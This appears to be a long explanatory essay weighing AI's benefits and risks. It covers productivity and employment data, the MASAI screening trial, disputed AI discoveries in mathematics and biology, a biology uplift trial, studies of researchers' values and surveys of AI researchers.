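Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228 percent, so *X* is 3.28 at the next stage, the number of files changed. If people do no more work than before, the formula gives *Y* = 1.54, an increase of 54 percent, compared with a measured 51 percent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise *Y* to only 1.59, because someone still has to do the human part. The model is highly simplified, and its limits aren't permanent. Agents increased pull requests by more than the formula predicts, probably because they can prepare pull requests as well as write the code.

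More software reached the public. New applications on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Growth also sped up, or a decline ended, in Google's app store and its store for Chrome browser extensions. But Demirer and colleagues found no increase in any of the three stores in the total ratings or downloads that each month's new products received in their first three months. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 percent.

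The data can't show whether the additional apps are poor or people have no time to find them. The measure also misses some possible benefits, such as those from software that companies write for themselves and improvements to apps that people already use. An app built for a single disabled relative might do a great deal of good but add only one download to the total. Still, a company that counted code or releases would have reported a large success while the public used new apps no more than before.

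### The Turing Trap

A successful AI product may still leave some people worse off. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that researchers had been too eager to build machines that imitate people. An employer can use such a machine to replace workers, who then lose bargaining power. If a machine can do a clerk's whole job for $20,000 a year, the clerk can't hold out for much more than that. But when the machine is useless without a clerk, the employer still has to hire one, who can demand a share of what the two produce together. The trap is that people who lose economic power also tend to lose the political power they would need to change course.

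Brynjolfsson thinks that extending what people can do also offers larger gains than automating their work. He imagines that the inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of pottery and leisure, but no vaccines or aircraft, because no Greek worker was making those. He accepts some automation, but thinks technologists, business leaders and policymakers have excessive incentives to prefer it, including US taxes that are heavier on labour than on capital.

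There is still a good case for automation. A machine that does a lawyer's whole job competently could help a person who can't afford a lawyer a lot. A tool that makes lawyers more productive would help that person little unless lawyers lowered their fees. Cheaper production can also increase employment if sales grow enough.

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, replied to Brynjolfsson in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that automating one person's skill can extend what another person can do. London taxi drivers spend years memorising the city's streets. Satellite navigation automated that skill, which let many people who had never studied the streets work as drivers. A designer can't easily tell in advance whether such a product will mostly replace workers or help them. The reply is weaker against Brynjolfsson's fear that workers would lose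 bargaining power, because if machines could do almost every job, few workers would be left for automation to help.

### Young workers

Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen later looked for such effects in records from the payroll company ADP, which covered 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Several prominent studies similarly combine an estimate of exposure to AI with employment data, as Brookings explains. Researchers can use this design without knowing which employers use AI, but without that information they can't show directly that AI caused a change.

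They found no sign of widespread job losses. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. This harm is hard to see because nobody can identify the people who would have been hired.

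The declines occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising where they use it to help with their own work. This fits the argument of *The Turing Trap*, but other things were changing at the same time. When the first version of the study appeared in 2025, critics objected immediately, as Fortune (2026) reports. Brynjolfsson and colleagues examine several rival explanations:

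- Interest rates rose in 2022 and may have led some employers to stop hiring. But the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and it remains after an adjustment for how sensitive each occupation is to them.
- Technology companies may have hired too many people during the pandemic. The gap remains without those companies, and also without computer occupations.
- Remote work may have made employers reluctant to take on beginners. Adjusting for it doesn't remove the gap either.
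- Demand for graduates may have fallen for some other reason. The gap does shrink after an adjustment for education. This is ambiguous, because AI may be best at the sort of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of its effect.

Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, around the time of the pandemic, although exposed occupations had returned to roughly their earlier relative position by November 2022. The sample overrepresents large companies and exposed occupations, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have the same direction but have become more sensitive to methodological details. They call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured the effect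 of AI.

SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. These findings support the existence of a gap, but the timing makes it hard to attribute all of it to AI, since ChatGPT wasn't available until the last weeks of that year. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody yet knows how much.

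### A trial that measured health

Randomized trials, which doctors use, are a better way to separate a product's effect from other changes. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast cancer screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays. In AI screening, a program gave the X-rays a risk score. One radiologist then read the low-risk X-rays and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked by the program. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have been alike in other respects.

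Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that AI-supported screening found 338 cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women), while standard screening found 262 (5.0 per 1,000). False-positive rates were similar, at 1.5 percent with AI and 1.4 percent without, and radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings with AI. These would be excellent results for a product, but finding more cancers doesn't necessarily make women healthier. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and a woman who learns of one may have surgery she doesn't need.

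The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a woman's screening has found nothing and before her next one is due. These cancers tend to be more aggressive, and the woman has gone without treatment in the meantime. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that there were 82 in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the control group (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would count as no worse if the upper end of that interval was below 1.20, and it was. The interval also includes 1, so the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

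The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would therefore not have been found before the next screening. Some may have been dangerous cancers that doctors caught years early, and others may have been harmless. Later screening rounds should help to tell them apart, because early detection now should mean fewer cancers later. The trial wasn't designed to measure deaths. It also tested only one AI program with fairly experienced radiologists, so a hospital with different software or less experienced staff might get different results.

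MASAI also shows that AI can both replace people's work and help them with it, since the program took over many second readings and helped radiologists with the readings that remained. Radiologists did about 61,000 readings in the AI group and 110,000 in the other. Patients will gain if hospitals use the time saved to see women with symptoms sooner, but if hospitals employ fewer radiologists, most of the gain will go to whoever pays for the screening.

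## What does AI for science contribute to each goal?

The MASAI researchers measured what happened to patients, but much of the public case for AI research rests on more distant benefits, from discoveries that might one day lead to new medicines, materials or sources of energy. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the United Nations Security Council that AI could soon bring "profound progress" on diseases that have afflicted people for millennia, as The Irish Times reports in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). When OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results two weeks later, it said its aim was to "enable further progress in mathematics", according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

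The US government made a similar promise in November 2025, when President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), published in the Federal Register, compares the programme to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Department of Energy to train models on federal scientific data and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The department's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) sets a goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American research.

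Other stated purposes are national security, "energy dominance" and technological leadership. The order lists six priority areas, including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, but doesn't mention disease. Each year the department must report on research outcomes such as scientific advances, publications and prototypes. Those outcomes would show whether the programme had produced more research, but not whether people were healthier or paid less for electricity.

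Scientific discovery is an attractive justification for AI research because hardly anyone objects to curing diseases, and it can also help companies sell products. Anthropic announced a drug discovery programme for neglected diseases that pharmaceutical companies wouldn't pursue, and R&D World reports that the company presented it partly as a way to gain credibility with pharmaceutical customers. Information Age suggests that success in mathematics may make OpenAI's models look closer to AGI shortly before the company sells shares to the public. These motives are a good reason to check the claims, though profiting from a discovery doesn't make it less real.

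### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, is probably the best-known success of AI for science. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Finding that shape by experiment is slow and expensive. As Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, AlphaFold learned from known shapes to predict unknown ones, which avoids much of the time and expense. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

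AlphaFold 2 compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other species. If the amino acids at two positions tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. A neural network combines many such clues with what it has learned from known structures to predict the positions of the atoms. It also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

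AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but doesn't explain how the chain folds into it. Biologists need other methods to learn which part folds first or what the protein does in a cell. By Norvig's standard, AlphaFold's success with unfamiliar proteins suggests that it has captured some of the regularity behind folding, though nobody can extract a theory of folding from its parameters. It explains nothing about minds, so it contributes little to the science goal as this field has understood it.

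Other researchers can use the predictions to make discoveries. Biologists usually look for new members of an enzyme family by searching for similar sequences, but distant relatives can keep a similar shape long after their sequences have diverged. The Innovative Genomics Institute reports that Jennifer Doudna and colleagues combined AlphaFold 2's predicted structures with older computational tools to find previously unidentified Cas13 enzymes, which cut RNA. This discovery contributes to biology and perhaps to biotechnology.

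Documented medical uses of AI for science tend to come early in the development of a treatment. In 2022, for example, Matthew Higgins and colleagues at Oxford used an AlphaFold prediction to help work out the structure of Pfs48/45, a malaria protein that is a vaccine candidate. The structure shows where protective antibodies attach. Vaccine designers still have to make something that provokes those antibodies and then test it on people. AlphaFold can save years of work on a structure without shortening the trials, so the number of structures it has predicted is a poor measure of how much patients have benefited.

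### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians don't need clinical trials, so AI could make a finished contribution there much sooner. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written largely by a model it hadn't released. They cover 372 groups of related results, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it thought significant enough. One manuscript claims a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Another claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros whose real part is above 7/8. (The Riemann hypothesis, which remains unproved, would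 lower that limit to 1/2.)

About 42 percent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, Infobae reports in *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). An OpenAI representative said the company had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae, relying on *Scientific American*, says experts had detected the error in the withdrawn papers.

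Three withdrawals out of 722 don't establish a low error rate, because mathematicians had barely started checking. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the proofs without a Lean version.

Mathematicians still have to examine the statement and assumptions of a theorem proved in Lean, and decide whether the result matters. Lean checks that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the formal statement expresses the problem people cared about. For example, Lean will accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 has a certain property, whatever the property is, because there are no such numbers.

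Mathematicians also want to understand a proof. Work on a hard problem often produces a technique that they can use elsewhere, and they may not be able to extract it from a proof they can't read. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a senior colleague couldn't follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. Michael Douglas of Harvard, by contrast, said that the release began a new era for mathematics.

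If most of the results survive, they will be strong evidence that the replication aim has succeeded in part of research mathematics. OpenAI says that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. Dividing 372 by 4,000 does not give a success rate, because one group may contain several problems and OpenAI selected what to publish. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Several mathematicians suspect that the model generated some of the questions itself, because they are so specific. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American* on this point. The origin of the questions matters because a question that nobody has asked before can be open without being difficult.

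A correct result may also already be known. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder reports in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. This was useful, but the staff withdrew their larger claim.

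OpenAI's next dispute of this kind is harder to resolve. In September 2026 the company published a claimed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had also been working on it, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

### Who found the enzymes?

Anthropic faced a similar complaint in the same month. In Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company introduced a biology laboratory and its first result. Its scientists wanted to know whether Claude could notice oddities in DNA, as biologists had when they saw the unusual repeats that led to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. They chose to search for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The work went as follows:

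1. About 950 Claude agents searched databases for 21 hours and collected more than 200,000 possible reverse transcriptase genes.
2. They picked out about 3,500 candidate systems, then reduced these to around 20 for closer study.
3. One agent examined the DNA beside a reverse transcriptase gene in a virus that infects bacteria. It reported a unit of about 200 DNA letters that occurred again and again, near a gene for a protein of unknown function.
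4. Anthropic's scientists put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria, which made small RNA molecules from them.

Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The company acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but claims to be the first to recognise the repeats and the other gene as parts of a larger system, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Its early experiments haven't yet shown that the supposed enzyme is active, or that it uses the RNA molecules, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026). Amodei told the Security Council that the finding was "preliminary" but might provide a new way to edit genes, Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

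Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says he found the same systems in 2022. He and his colleagues call them jumbotrons, after the unusually large viruses that carry them. They hadn't published a paper, but a company that Mestre advised included the enzymes in a patent application in 2023. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, confirmed that he and others in the field had known about the systems for years. Mestre seems to have found them first, although Anthropic may well have been unaware of his work.

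Mestre also suspects that his work helped Claude. He had shared drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript on jumbotrons with it. His group had also given Claude its unpublished analysis of the 2022 experiment on infected bacteria that Anthropic later used as evidence. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre concedes that the overlap could be a coincidence.

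Anthropic's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, contains some evidence for the company's account. The records of the search show Claude reading the DNA and recognising the repeats. Yoon and colleagues trace this recognition to internal signals in the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that Claude noticed the pattern during the search, but weaker evidence that nothing in its training had made it more likely to look there. An independent investigator could test for such an influence by searching the training data for Mestre's text, or by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before he shared it.

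Some biologists object to calling such a finding a "discovery", regardless of who made it first. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising *MIT Technology Review*, describes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. CRISPR supports this view, since its repeats became useful only after people had worked out their function. But somebody had to notice the repeats before anyone could study them. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, called Anthropic's repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that the company released.

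### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

We can learn little about AI's effect on science as a whole from disputes over single discoveries. Hao and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model, BERT, to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI, and checked it against a sample labelled by human experts. The model's F1 score was 0.875. F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the papers it picked that really used AI, and the share of all papers using AI that it picked. If the two shares were equal, about one in eight of its picks would be wrong and it would miss about one in eight of the AI papers. It identified 310,957 papers as using AI, or 0.75 percent of the total.

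Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior scientists who used it took 7.33 years on average to lead a project, compared with 8.70 for those who didn't. However, there may be fewer junior positions, because teams using AI averaged 1.99 junior members, compared with 2.89 on other teams.

Part of the difference in output could arise even if AI had no effect. In their career analysis, Hao and colleagues count anyone who has published at least one AI paper as an AI scientist, so people who publish more are more likely to be counted. If every paper had a 1 percent chance of using AI, someone with 50 papers would have a 39 percent chance of counting as an AI scientist, and someone with 5 papers a 5 percent chance. The difference remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, so this explanation is less likely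 to account for all of it. They acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Their method also misses AI use that a title or abstract doesn't mention, such as a chatbot's help with code.

To measure the range of topics, they used another program to turn each paper into a list of 768 numbers, which act as coordinates that place papers on similar subjects close together. They then drew batches of papers and measured how wide an area each batch covered. The typical batch of AI papers covered 4.63 percent less than the typical batch of other papers. The most likely reason is the availability of data, since AI papers were concentrated in areas where researchers already had plenty. For example, there is much less data for a machine to learn from about how life began than about common proteins.

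Hao and colleagues also checked how often papers that cite the same research cite one another. Papers citing AI research had 22 percent fewer of these links, or about 7 for every 9 among papers citing other research. They take this as a sign that scientists crowd around a popular result without building a new field together.

Their abstract says that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics that scientists study, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. The 4.63 percent is the difference between papers that use AI and papers that don't. Fewer than one in a hundred papers use AI, so they can't have narrowed science as a whole by anything close to that much. By contrast, an AI paper together with the papers that cite it covered 3.46 percent more ground than a comparable group without AI. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reviews this research and concludes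 that AI may make it easier to search near what scientists already know and harder to search far from it, and that its overall effect on creativity is uncertain.

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett had warned in *Nature* in 2024 that scientists might not notice such a narrowing, and might produce more while understanding less. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, they argue that people who rely on AI may believe they understand more than they do. A scientist may mistake a good prediction for an explanation, think she is considering every hypothesis when she is considering only those that AI tools can test, or regard a tool as objective when its training data reflect somebody's point of view.

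Yoon and colleagues offer a partial answer. They point out that conventional programs for searching DNA sort what they find by features chosen beforehand, so they miss other kinds of anomalies. A language model that reads the sequences may detect anomalies that nobody specified. If so, AI could widen the search. This doesn't answer the worry about explanation. AlphaFold's users can avoid that mistake by remembering that they have a predicted shape and not an account of folding, but this becomes harder if scientists get the hypothesis, the analysis and the written paper from the same system.

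### Biology and misuse

A system that speeds up biology could help someone make a vaccine or a dangerous virus, so human benefit and safety can conflict even when the system works as its designers intended. A simple example is the drug-design program that produced toxic molecules after researchers reversed a sign. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

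By the summer of 2025, leading models had outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. But someone who gets good written advice can still contaminate a cell culture. Hong and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial that summer, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use language models, and the other had only the internet.

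The models made no clear difference. The main sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2 percent of the group with language models and 6.6 percent of the group without them. The group with models did better at four of the five individual tasks, most noticeably at growing cells (69 against 55 percent), but none of these differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have been a moderate hindrance or a large help. So few people in either group finished the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on completion.

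The trial also used models from mid-2025, and later ones are considerably more capable. It tested advice to beginners, whereas newer systems can do more of the work themselves. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two later models designed proteins for 15 targets with very little human involvement. More than 20 percent of the designs worked, with rates for individual targets ranging from 0 to 90 percent. Anthropic expects experts to get better results than it did. If the same is true of dangerous work, trained biologists may gain the most, and a trial with novices would be weak evidence about them.

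Anthropic says that its laboratory doesn't handle pathogens that can infect people, and that human scientists carry out all the experiments. Amodei hasn't ruled out letting Claude operate the equipment later, with safeguards. The Genesis Mission order goes further by requiring the Department of Energy to review which federal laboratories could run experiments directed by AI. It also requires strict vetting of users and security for data, but has no specific provision on biological misuse. Vaccine researchers need to ask how viruses infect cells, so vetting users is less crude than having a model refuse all such questions. Vetting would still shut out some honest scientists without a recognised employer, and it wouldn't stop a vetted scientist with bad intentions.

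## What do AI researchers value?

Company leaders and governments promise new medicines and discoveries when they explain why AI research deserves support. Researchers seldom mention such benefits in the papers they write for one another. In surveys, though, nearly all of them express hopes and worries about how AI will affect people. It's hard to combine the evidence from papers and surveys because they cover different researchers in different years and can mislead in different ways.

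### What authors praise in their papers

The most careful reading of the papers is by Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. They took 100 of the most cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They chose highly cited papers because these both reflect and shape what the field admires, and conference papers because the limited space forces authors to decide what to emphasise. Over more than a year, they read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and annotated over 3,500 sentences. They recorded:

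- how the authors justified the project, on a four-step scale from not mentioning any need of society to making a rigorous case that the work would meet one
- every value that a sentence presented as desirable, starting from seven ethical principles and user rights and adding others as they came across them
- whether the authors discussed possible bad effects of the work
- who employed the authors and who funded them

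A "value" here means a property that people consider desirable in a particular kind of thing, such as speed in an antelope. An author who praises a method's speed is therefore describing a good method, without revealing her view of a good society.

Another reader might have annotated the sentences differently, so pairs of annotators worked separately on 40 percent of the papers. They agreed on the values 87 percent of the time. That sounds better than it is, because most values are absent from most sentences. If two people each ticked a value at random in 10 percent of sentences, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of them. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

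κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The annotators scored 0.45 on values, which is moderate, 0.60 on the scale for social need, and 0.79 on the scale for bad effects. They agreed well on which values were most common, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, so the ranking is more reliable than the label on any one sentence.

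Performance was the most common value, appearing in 96 of the 100 papers, often as a better score than earlier systems had achieved. Generalization, which means working well on new data or tasks, was second (89 papers), followed by building on past work (88), quantitative evidence (85), efficiency (84) and novelty (77). No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, although the annotators were looking for such values.

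Of the 100 papers, 68 didn't mention any societal need, 17 named one without explaining how the work would help, 11 gave some explanation, and 4 made a rigorous case. Ninety-eight didn't mention possible bad effects, one mentioned the possibility, and one discussed it.

Birhane and colleagues also argue that the field defines its values in ways that favour people who already have power. Their best example is efficiency. An efficient method could let a small laboratory use cheap computers, but only 15 percent of the papers that praised efficiency valued needing few resources. Many presented it as a way to handle larger models and more data. This supports Birhane and colleagues' view of what researchers cared about, but it doesn't show who benefits, because a method that makes large models cheaper may make small ones cheaper too.

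They report the growing presence of companies in two ways that are easy to confuse. One counts papers with at least one author employed by a company. The other also counts papers that a company helped to fund, so its figures are higher:

| Share of the highly cited papers with | 2008–09 | 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| An author from any company | 24% | 55% |
| An author from a big technology company | 13% | 47% |
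| Any company tie, through authors or funding | 45% | 79% |
| Any tie to a big technology company | 21% | 66% |

Companies were less prominent in the conferences as a whole. An automated count by Ahmed and Wahed, which Birhane and colleagues cite, found company authors on 30 percent of ICML papers and 35 percent of NeurIPS papers in 2019. A paper's tie to a company doesn't show that the company chose the research question.

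### Larger samples and later papers

The newest papers in that sample are from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and the field has grown a great deal since. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 56,800 papers at five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024, more than a fifth of them from 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), which uses a slightly different set of conferences, finds that annual output rose from about 2,445 papers in 2017 to nearly 19,800 in 2025, too many for anyone to read sentence by sentence.

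Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, therefore tried to automate the work. They collected 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, covering 32 subfields of computer science, and reduced the values to ten. Two concern people outside the field. One covers fairness, privacy and ethics, and the other covers implications for society. Two team members labelled 1,032 sentences by hand, and the team used some of these to build programs that recognise each value from lists of words.

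Jiang and colleagues found that authors in computer vision emphasise performance, generalizability and novelty, much as Birhane and colleagues had found for machine learning. Authors in fields that combine computing with another subject, such as computational biology, mention openness more and novelty less. Between 2013 and 2022, seven of the ten values they studied became more common in AI abstracts. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that AI researchers had learned to state their values more clearly. It could also mean that researchers had learned to promote their work, since an author competing with ten times as many papers has good reason to call a method novel, simple and efficient in the same abstract.

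On about 310 test sentences, the programs' F1 scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 across the ten values, where 1 would be perfect. If only one sentence in 20 expressed some value, its score would depend on about 15 examples. Word lists also have trouble with values that authors imply, as when "propose a technique" suggests novelty. Birhane and colleagues had tried automatic methods and found that these methods favoured values that are easy to spot.

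Jiang and colleagues used only abstracts, which is a more serious problem for questions about human benefit. They warn against drawing conclusions about full papers from their data. In the earlier study, authors who mentioned real-world uses mostly did so only in the introduction, so a program given only the abstract could miss many of these remarks.

Neither study covers the papers of the past few years. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* reaches 2024, but it measures how well authors document their experiments, not whether they mention society. It classed 92 percent of the papers as empirical, meaning that they test something, but that figure doesn't separate papers that test an explanation from papers that compare scores.

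### Can a paper reveal a motive?

Birhane and colleagues say that authors write conference papers to win reviewers' approval, so the papers show what authors believe their community values. The 68 papers that don't mention whether the work helps anyone therefore don't establish that most researchers are indifferent to this.

A paper can give the wrong impression of a researcher's motives. Suppose a researcher develops a faster way to compare images because a hospital missed her father's tumour. Reviewers want to know whether the method is faster, and she has only a few pages to convince them, so she leaves her father out. Her paper is counted among the 68 that don't mention a social need. Another researcher, who wants only a promotion, opens his paper with a sentence about cancer, and it is counted among the 17 that mention a social need without developing the point.

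NeurIPS provided a rough test of how much the format matters. In 2020 its organisers began to require a statement of each paper's broader impact, good and bad. Authors who would have said nothing in 2019 now had to write something, and thousands of people are unlikely to have changed their motives in a year. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues analysed a sample of the 2020 statements and found that authors discussed topics such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but varied in how specific they were and how certain they sounded. Authors had therefore left broader impact out of earlier papers partly because the conference didn't ask for it.

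The statements are not much better as evidence of motives, though. An author can think of a consequence after finishing the research without ever having cared about it. Birhane and colleagues quote the complaint that such statements are merely a "bureaucratic constraint". In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist on which authors report, among other things, whether they have discussed possible negative effects on society. A checklist takes less effort to complete, and this one also covers proofs and experiments. In 2025, AAAI still listed among its open questions whether reviewers need training to assess impact statements consistently.

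Researchers also have good reason to leave benefits out of some papers, because they can't foresee them. The statisticians who first worked out the mathematics of hidden Markov models could hardly have known that it would later let people dictate letters when they couldn't use their hands. If they had been made to name a benefit, they would probably have named the wrong one. A rule that favoured papers with a clear social purpose would have put their work at a disadvantage.

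This defence is much weaker for research whose uses are obvious. The 100 papers include work on identifying people in images, swapping faces and generating video. None of that work mentions surveillance or misleading videos, though people had already written a good deal about both. And if nobody can foresee where basic research will lead, researchers can't use that uncertainty to claim that it will do more good than harm.

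The rewards described in the papers may matter more than researchers' motives. Even a researcher with the best intentions has to publish, so if reviewers ask for a better score, someone motivated by a father's illness and someone who wants a promotion will both work on improving their scores. Wagstaff made a similar complaint about what conferences reward.

### How much research is about safety?

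The topics researchers work on may also indicate what they value. The usual estimate, from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, is that about 2 percent of AI research concerns safety. The Observatory used automated classification to count articles from 2017 to 2022, so the estimate is old and is weak evidence about the unpublished work companies have done since then.

Articles about safety are also hard to count because they are so rare. Suppose that 2 percent of articles are about safety, and that a program finds 80 percent of them but also wrongly picks 1 percent of the rest. The measured share will be about 2.6 percent (0.8 × 2 + 0.01 × 98), and more than a third of the articles picked won't be about safety. The definition of safety matters at least as much, because counters have to decide whether to include a study of a face-recognition program that makes more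 mistakes with darker-skinned women, or a method that stops a self-driving car from misreading a damaged road sign.

A looser question gives a very different answer. In AAAI's survey, 67.5 percent of those who answered questions on ethics, safety and the alignment of AI with human values said the subject was relevant or very relevant to their own research. The two figures are compatible, because someone who builds a medical program may reasonably think safety relevant to her work without ever publishing an article about it. Respondents also chose which subjects to answer questions on, and people who work on ethics or safety were probably more likely to choose this one.

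### Who answers surveys?

Most researchers ignore surveys, and this can distort the results far more than the size of the sample does. Suppose that 40 percent of AI researchers want to slow the field down, and that 14 percent of them reply to a survey, compared with 7 percent of other researchers. If 10,000 people are invited, 560 who want to slow down will reply, along with 420 others. The response rate will be about 10 percent, and 57 percent of those who reply will want to slow down. Inviting more people would reduce the random error in that figure but would not correct the bias.

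AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI since 2016. In September 2026, it published its latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, based on answers collected in December 2024. AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, though its own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the results, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. It thinks the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the companies with the most advanced models, because these companies now publish less at such venues.

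Respondents estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023. The average was 18.3 percent because some people gave much higher figures. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

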